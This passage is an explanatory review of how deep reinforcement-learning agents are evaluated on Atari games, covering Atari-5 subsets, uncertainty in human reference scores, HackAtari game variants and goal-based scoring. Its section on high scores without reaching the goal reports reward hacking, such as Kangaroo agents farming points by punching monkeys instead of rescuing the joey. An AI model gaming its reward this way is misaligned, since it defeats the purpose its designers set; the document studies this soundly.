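Choosing games well evidently matters more than choosing many, since a single well-chosen game predicted better than DQN's original seven. But an error of 10% is still larger than many claimed improvements. For example, the human reference scores 100% in every game, so its true median is 100%, but the formula predicts about 85%.

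Atari-5's error was larger for a paper outside the original data, where it underestimated the medians of the paper's four agents by 13% to 26%. The errors were similar in size, so comparing the agents with Rainbow, the best of the four, brought them below 10%. C51 and IQN still swapped ranks. Aitchison and colleagues therefore advise comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

Atari-5 is a sensible way to test a new idea because it takes less than a tenth of the usual computation. But it is poor evidence of general ability, because it predicts hard-exploration games badly and estimates the median score, which can be high even when an agent fails in nearly half the games. A small selection of games can miss poor performance in others. For example, agents that did well in Alien, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man or River Raid tended to do worse in Skiing, with correlations of about −0.5.

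### The human reference has no error bar

All these methods measure uncertainty in the agents' runs but treat the human and random reference scores as constants, as if another player, or the same player on another day, would have had the same average. Castro mentions in a footnote that "human" means DeepMind's games tester, but his intervals, like the others, don't account for the uncertainty of relying on one tester.

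To a first approximation, and treating the random reference as exact, the relative error of a human-normalised score is

√[ (SE(A) / (A − R))² + (SE(H) / (H − R))² ],

where SE(A) and SE(H) are the standard errors of the agent's and the human's average. More training runs reduce the first term. They do nothing to the second, which the usual intervals set to zero.

For Double Dunk, one of the Atari-5 games, Aitchison and colleagues list a random reference score of −18.55 and a human reference score of −16.4, a gap of only 2.15 points. An agent that scores 0 on average, neither winning nor losing, would therefore have a human-normalised score of about 863%.

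| Human average | Agent's human-normalised score |
|---|---|
| −17.4 | 1,613% |
| −16.4 (as listed) | 863% |
| −15.4 | 589% |

An error of one point, less than a basket is worth, could nearly double the result or cut it by a third. If the agent's average were uncertain by half a point either way, a conventional interval would run from 840% to 886%, making the result look more precise than it is.

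How much this affects a summary score depends on the method. The same one-point error would raise a 57-game mean by 13 percentage points or lower it by 5. Atari-5 gives Double Dunk little weight, so its predicted median would differ by only about 7% between the two extremes. The IQM would not change as long as Double Dunk stayed in the top quarter of scores.

A summary score does not protect against a human reference that is too low in most games, which could happen if the player had practised too little. For example, Derstroff and colleagues report an IQM of 1.10 for their best agent, with an interval of 1.04 to 1.16, and describe this as approximately human level. If a better-practised player's margin over random play were 10% larger in every game, the IQM would be 1.00 and the interval 0.95 to 1.05, so the result would no longer show that the agent beats the human reference.

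The paper's main finding would still hold. Describing objects by their position relative to the player, instead of on the screen, raised the IQM by 0.56. Normalising by the stronger human's scores would reduce the gain to 0.51, which is still far too large to be explained by chance.

In principle, a researcher could easily account for uncertainty in the human scores by resampling them along with the agent's runs and recalculating the human-normalised score each time. This requires individual scores from several players, but the usual 57-game table has only one average per game.

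### What papers do now

Researchers have adopted the 2021 recommendations, but unevenly. Lintunen and Machado follow them closely in their October 2026 paper on Wayfarer. They trained the agent five times on each of ten games and give the median, IQM, mean and optimality gap, all with 95% intervals. For DreamerV3 they had to use four runs, the most available for every game. Their experiments on which parts of Wayfarer matter use only three runs, so those intervals are probably too narrow.

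Derstroff and colleagues also trained each agent five times, and they give intervals for each agent and for the difference between agents. Other papers report the uncertainty but lead with the ranking. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks its learning method first on Atari by IQM, with 0.935 against 0.929 for the runner-up, but the interval it reports for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.11, so the two methods are indistinguishable at the end of training. Its evidence is stronger for the average over the whole of training, where the method leads by 0.072.

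This interval does not include the uncertainty that tuning adds. Zhang and colleagues compare each method at its best setting. The other two settings of ANO that they tried score 0.87 and 0.83, both below the 0.887 of PPO, the standard method they set out to improve. They call their 40 games the full Atari benchmark, although the customary set has 57.

*NASDAQ* gives a bootstrap interval for every game, except for DreamerV3's scores, which it copies from an earlier paper without intervals. Each interval comes from five runs, too few for a reliable interval on a single game, and some are still very wide. For example, SPR's average of 180 points in Bank Heist has an interval of 34 to 432, or roughly 3% to 57% of human level.

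*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports intervals that are remarkably narrow for three runs per game on 56 games. DQN's IQM, for example, is 1.89, with an interval of 1.88 to 1.90. The paper also compares IMPALA, an established agent, with a version of it that chooses sequences of actions. That version has a higher mean (18.0 against 16.6), almost the same median and a clearly lower IQM (2.69 against 3.17). More runs would not settle which of the two is better, because the mean, median and IQM measure different things.

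In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) use the median as their main measure and cite Agarwal and colleagues for the choice, although the 2021 paper recommends replacing the median with the IQM. Pham and colleagues report a median of 148% and an IQM of 197% for their agent on 49 games.

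## Experiments that change the games

An agent can beat the human reference score in a game without having learned what a person learns from it. In Pong, a person watches the ball, but the console-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball too, so an agent could do nearly as well by watching that paddle. Both strategies can earn the same score in the ordinary game, so one way to find out which one an agent uses is to change the game.

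### Built-in modes and difficulty levels

The ALE now offers the alternative modes and difficulty levels of the original cartridges, with 414 combinations across 48 games. Most differ only slightly from the default game, so researchers can use them to test whether an agent's skill carries over.

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN for 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of play, on the default versions of four games. They then tested it on nine variants without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents on each variant for the same number of frames. The table shows five of the nine variants, along with the score from repeating the best single action.

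| Variant | DQN trained on the default game | DQN trained on the variant | One repeated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| H.E.R.O., starting at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 68 | 2 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 754 | 193 |

Moving up while avoiding cars works in every mode of Freeway. After training on the default game, DQN scored 31.4 there, but only half that when some of the same cars sped up and slowed down. In heavier traffic, it did worse than a program that repeats one action. Its score in heavier traffic rose and then fell during training, a typical sign of overfitting.

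Farebrother and colleagues also tried two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large network weights. These helped in Freeway but lowered the score in Breakout. They were more useful when the agent could continue learning. In the Freeway variant with heavier traffic, an agent that had trained this way on the default game reached 25.4 after another 50 million frames, while an agent trained only on the variant reached 7.5 after 100 million. DQN had therefore learned something on the default game that it could reuse with more training.

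Most of these variants are harder than the default game, so people would probably score lower on them too. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the agent had learned the wrong thing.

### HackAtari: making the games easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, dealt with this problem by making games simpler. If an agent understands a game roughly as a person does, its performance should not collapse when the game gets easier. Their software, HackAtari, offers more than 200 variants of 33 games.

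The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game is running. In "lazy enemy" Pong, it checks the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, holds the opponent still by overwriting its vertical position with the previous value. The opponent can still return the ball, but the position of its paddle no longer shows where the ball is going.

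The researchers tested six agents that learn from pixels on 32 variants of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, with sticky actions, and could not learn during the test. For 15 of the games, the researchers also recruited people online to play the original and one variant.

Of the 160 people who finished, 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. (One passage in the paper gives 134, but the description of the study and the detailed results both give 128.) Each person played one game, with eight or nine people per game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variant for 15 minutes. They received £7, plus a bonus of up to £3 for good scores.

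The table gives average scores on the original and the variant for the people and two of the agents, PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA has a more complex network than the other agents, and its performance dropped least on the variants.

| Game | Change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Player becomes a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix | Player becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
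| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling | Only the top two pins | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing | Player is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes stand still in line | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
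| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong | Lazy enemy | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid | Player can shoot only when necessary | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
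| Star Gunner | No mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA outscored them in 12 of the originals but in only five of the variants.

Blüml and colleagues measure the change relative to random play:

change = [(V − R(variant)) − (O − R(original))] / |O − R(original)|

V is the score on the variant, O is the score on the original, and each R is the score from random play on that version of the game. In a Pong variant with a lazy opponent, PPO's lead over random play shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%, and IMPALA's lead shrank by 10%. People's lead over random play grew from 5.4 points to 8.4, a change of +55%, although they still lost badly to the opponent.

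By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents generally did worse. Bowling is a less clear failure than the other nine, because IMPALA's raw score rose but random play scored 90 on the variant. People lost 5% in Bank Heist and 37% in Ms. Pac-Man, where IMPALA lost 87% and PPO 98%. The researchers suggest that people were tired by then, or that they too had learned a safe route through one maze that didn't work in another.

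C51, a relative of DQN, averaged about 123,600 points in the original Seaquest, a human-normalised score of 294% with the usual reference scores. When HackAtari removed the sharks and enemy submarines, C51 scored nothing. A player can still earn points in this version by rescuing divers, as the online players did, but C51 had evidently learned to score by shooting.

### How strong is the HackAtari evidence?

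IMPALA's averages look better than its game-by-game results. Its interquartile mean stayed above the human reference on the variants, which is evidence that these agents can do more than repeat what worked in training. But this mean leaves out the lowest quarter of the results, where total failures fall, and it uses human reference scores from the original games. People scored almost five times as much in Seaquest once the enemies were removed, so 100% is probably too low a standard for at least some of the variants.

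For the human study, Blüml and colleagues picked variants on which most agents did badly and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before. This selection makes the agents look worse, so the count of 10 in 15 is not an estimate of how often agents fail when a game gets easier. Some other changes helped the agents. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, DQN's score quadrupled and IMPALA's rose to 878,106. In another version of Freeway with stopped cars, PPO made about 39 crossings, more than in the original, while IMPALA made only 11, so which agent looks more robust can depend on where the cars stop.

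The study also treated people and agents differently:

- Everyone played the variant last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. A group that played the original twice would have shown how much.
- The sample instruction page, for Freeway, told players that all the cars had stopped. The agents had to cope without an explanation.
- People could adapt during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the agents' networks were fixed.
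- People were beginners with plenty of room to improve, while some agents were already close to the maximum score.

This makes the percentage changes for people and agents hard to compare directly, but it doesn't explain why PPO went from winning at Pong by 18 points to losing by 15.

Some variants are stronger evidence than others. In Asterix, random play scored almost ten times as much when the player became Obelix, so the variant seems to award more points for the same play. The colour changes are also hard to interpret because agents like PPO take greyscale images as input. Colours that look very different to a person can look alike in grey, so a red boxer may be harder for the agent to detect. Removing the enemies from Seaquest or stopping the opponent in Pong is more informative, because those changes clearly make the game easier.

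Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that Atari games are visually simple, so the results may not carry over to more realistic tasks, and that agents could eventually overfit to HackAtari's particular changes. They also note that the variants have no common scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a drop hard to interpret. The title's claim is narrow, because a footnote defines "intelligence" in the paper as the ability to adapt to simplifications like these.

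### Does it help to show agents objects?

Agents might cope better if they received a list of objects and positions instead of pixels. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents. Colour changes hardly affected them, but most still did much worse when the rules or movements changed. The best agent chose its actions with decision trees and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games.

Derstroff and colleagues gave their agent positions relative to the player, and it lost only 4% of its score on HackAtari variants. An otherwise identical agent that received positions on the screen lost 30%. If a cauldron in Asterix is five pixels to the player's right, the first agent gets the same numbers wherever the player is on the screen, so it has to learn the right response only once.

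These percentages measure the loss relative to the lowest possible score, not random play, so they are not comparable with those of Blüml and colleagues. The agents also got the objects' positions from the console's memory instead of finding them on the screen. Still, both agents trained only on the original games, so training on a single version does not by itself make an agent fragile.

### High scores without reaching the goal

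Agents can also play the original game in ways its designers didn't intend, as the agent that kept collecting reappearing bonuses in Bank Heist did. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top of the screen to rescue her joey while monkeys try to stop her. Punching monkeys also earns points, and some agents stay near the bottom and do little else. Reward clipping can strengthen this incentive by making a punch worth as much as any other reward.

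Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Machado and colleagues concluded in 2017 that a score is not necessarily a sign of progress in AI, but they kept using scores because the rest of the field did.

In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring progress towards the goals in the games' manuals as well as the score. They counted the divers an agent picked up in Seaquest and recorded how far up the platforms it got in Kangaroo. They used these measures to compare their own agent, NEXUS, with agents that train only on points. All the agents played a reimplementation of the Atari games and received lists of objects instead of pixels.

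NEXUS learns several skills, such as climbing and collecting fruit, and a separate part chooses among them. The researchers use a language model to draft the skills, a reward for each and rules for choosing among them from the manual, then correct the draft. In the "symbolic" version, the rules alone determine the skill. In the "mixed" version, the rules narrow down the options and a neural network picks one. In the "neural" version, a network chooses without the rules.

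| Agent | Kangaroo, points | Kangaroo, share of level completed | Seaquest, points | Seaquest, divers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 550 | 33% | 915 | 6.7 |
| PQN, a variant of DQN | 950 | 47% | 1,361 | 4.8 |
| NEXUS, neural | 1,889 | 71% | 2,101 | 9.2 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 1,030 | 84% | 2,229 | 12.4 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 909 | 86% | 2,186 | 10.8 |

Points and progress can rank the same agents differently. In Kangaroo, PQN and the mixed version of NEXUS earn almost the same number of points, about 30% of human level with the usual reference scores, but the mixed version gets nearly twice as far towards the joey. The neural version of NEXUS earns twice as many points as the mixed one but completes less of the level on average, although its results vary widely between runs.

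NEXUS got its information about what each game is about from the manual and the researchers, so the comparison does not show that it is better at working this out. PQN still did much worse than NEXUS when given the same extra rewards, so the way NEXUS combines its skills seems to matter too. Even knowing the goal, NEXUS could still do worse when the game changed. Without enemies, the symbolic version's progress in Kangaroo fell from 84% of the level to 52%, although in Seaquest it picked up more than three times as many divers.

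Goal-based scoring is useful where a game has an obvious goal apart from its points. In Bowling, the goal is to score points, so nothing would change. For other games, researchers would have to decide what counts as progress, and they could be tempted to choose measures that suit their own agents. The original score avoids this problem because the game's designers chose it without any agent in mind. Agents can also find shortcuts in a new measure. For example, an agent trained to reach high platforms might ignore the joey. It therefore makes sense to report goals alongside points, as Emunds and colleagues do, rather than in place of them.

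### Did the benchmark ever promise transfer?

Defenders of the ALE can reply that it was never meant to test agents on altered games. Farebrother and colleagues themselves describe the challenge as doing well in as many games as possible with one learning algorithm. The algorithm is supposed to be general, but each agent only needs to play the game it was trained on. Machado and colleagues likewise treat transferring knowledge between games as an open problem, and note that most researchers train a separate agent for each game.

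On this view, an agent that watches the opponent's paddle in Pong has made no mistake, because the paddle was a reliable guide throughout training and the game never rewarded the agent for ignoring it. The reply is a convincing defence of the score, because C51 did earn those points in Seaquest, even though it failed in a different version.

It is less convincing as a defence of broader claims about what the agents have learned. In the 2015 DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues wrote that agents facing real-world complexity must "generalize past experience to new situations", and they presented DQN as a step towards that. A high score in the training game is weak evidence of this ability, because an agent can score well by relying on details that happen to stay the same throughout training.

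A fairer test of adaptation would give agents time to learn the altered game, as people had. People would probably still have a large advantage. The online players had 15 minutes, or 54,000 frames, on a variant. The ordinary DQN of Farebrother and colleagues scored only 2.9 on the Freeway variant with heavier traffic after 10 million frames of further training, or 46 hours of play. The version with the remedies for overfitting reached 20.2 after the same amount of training.
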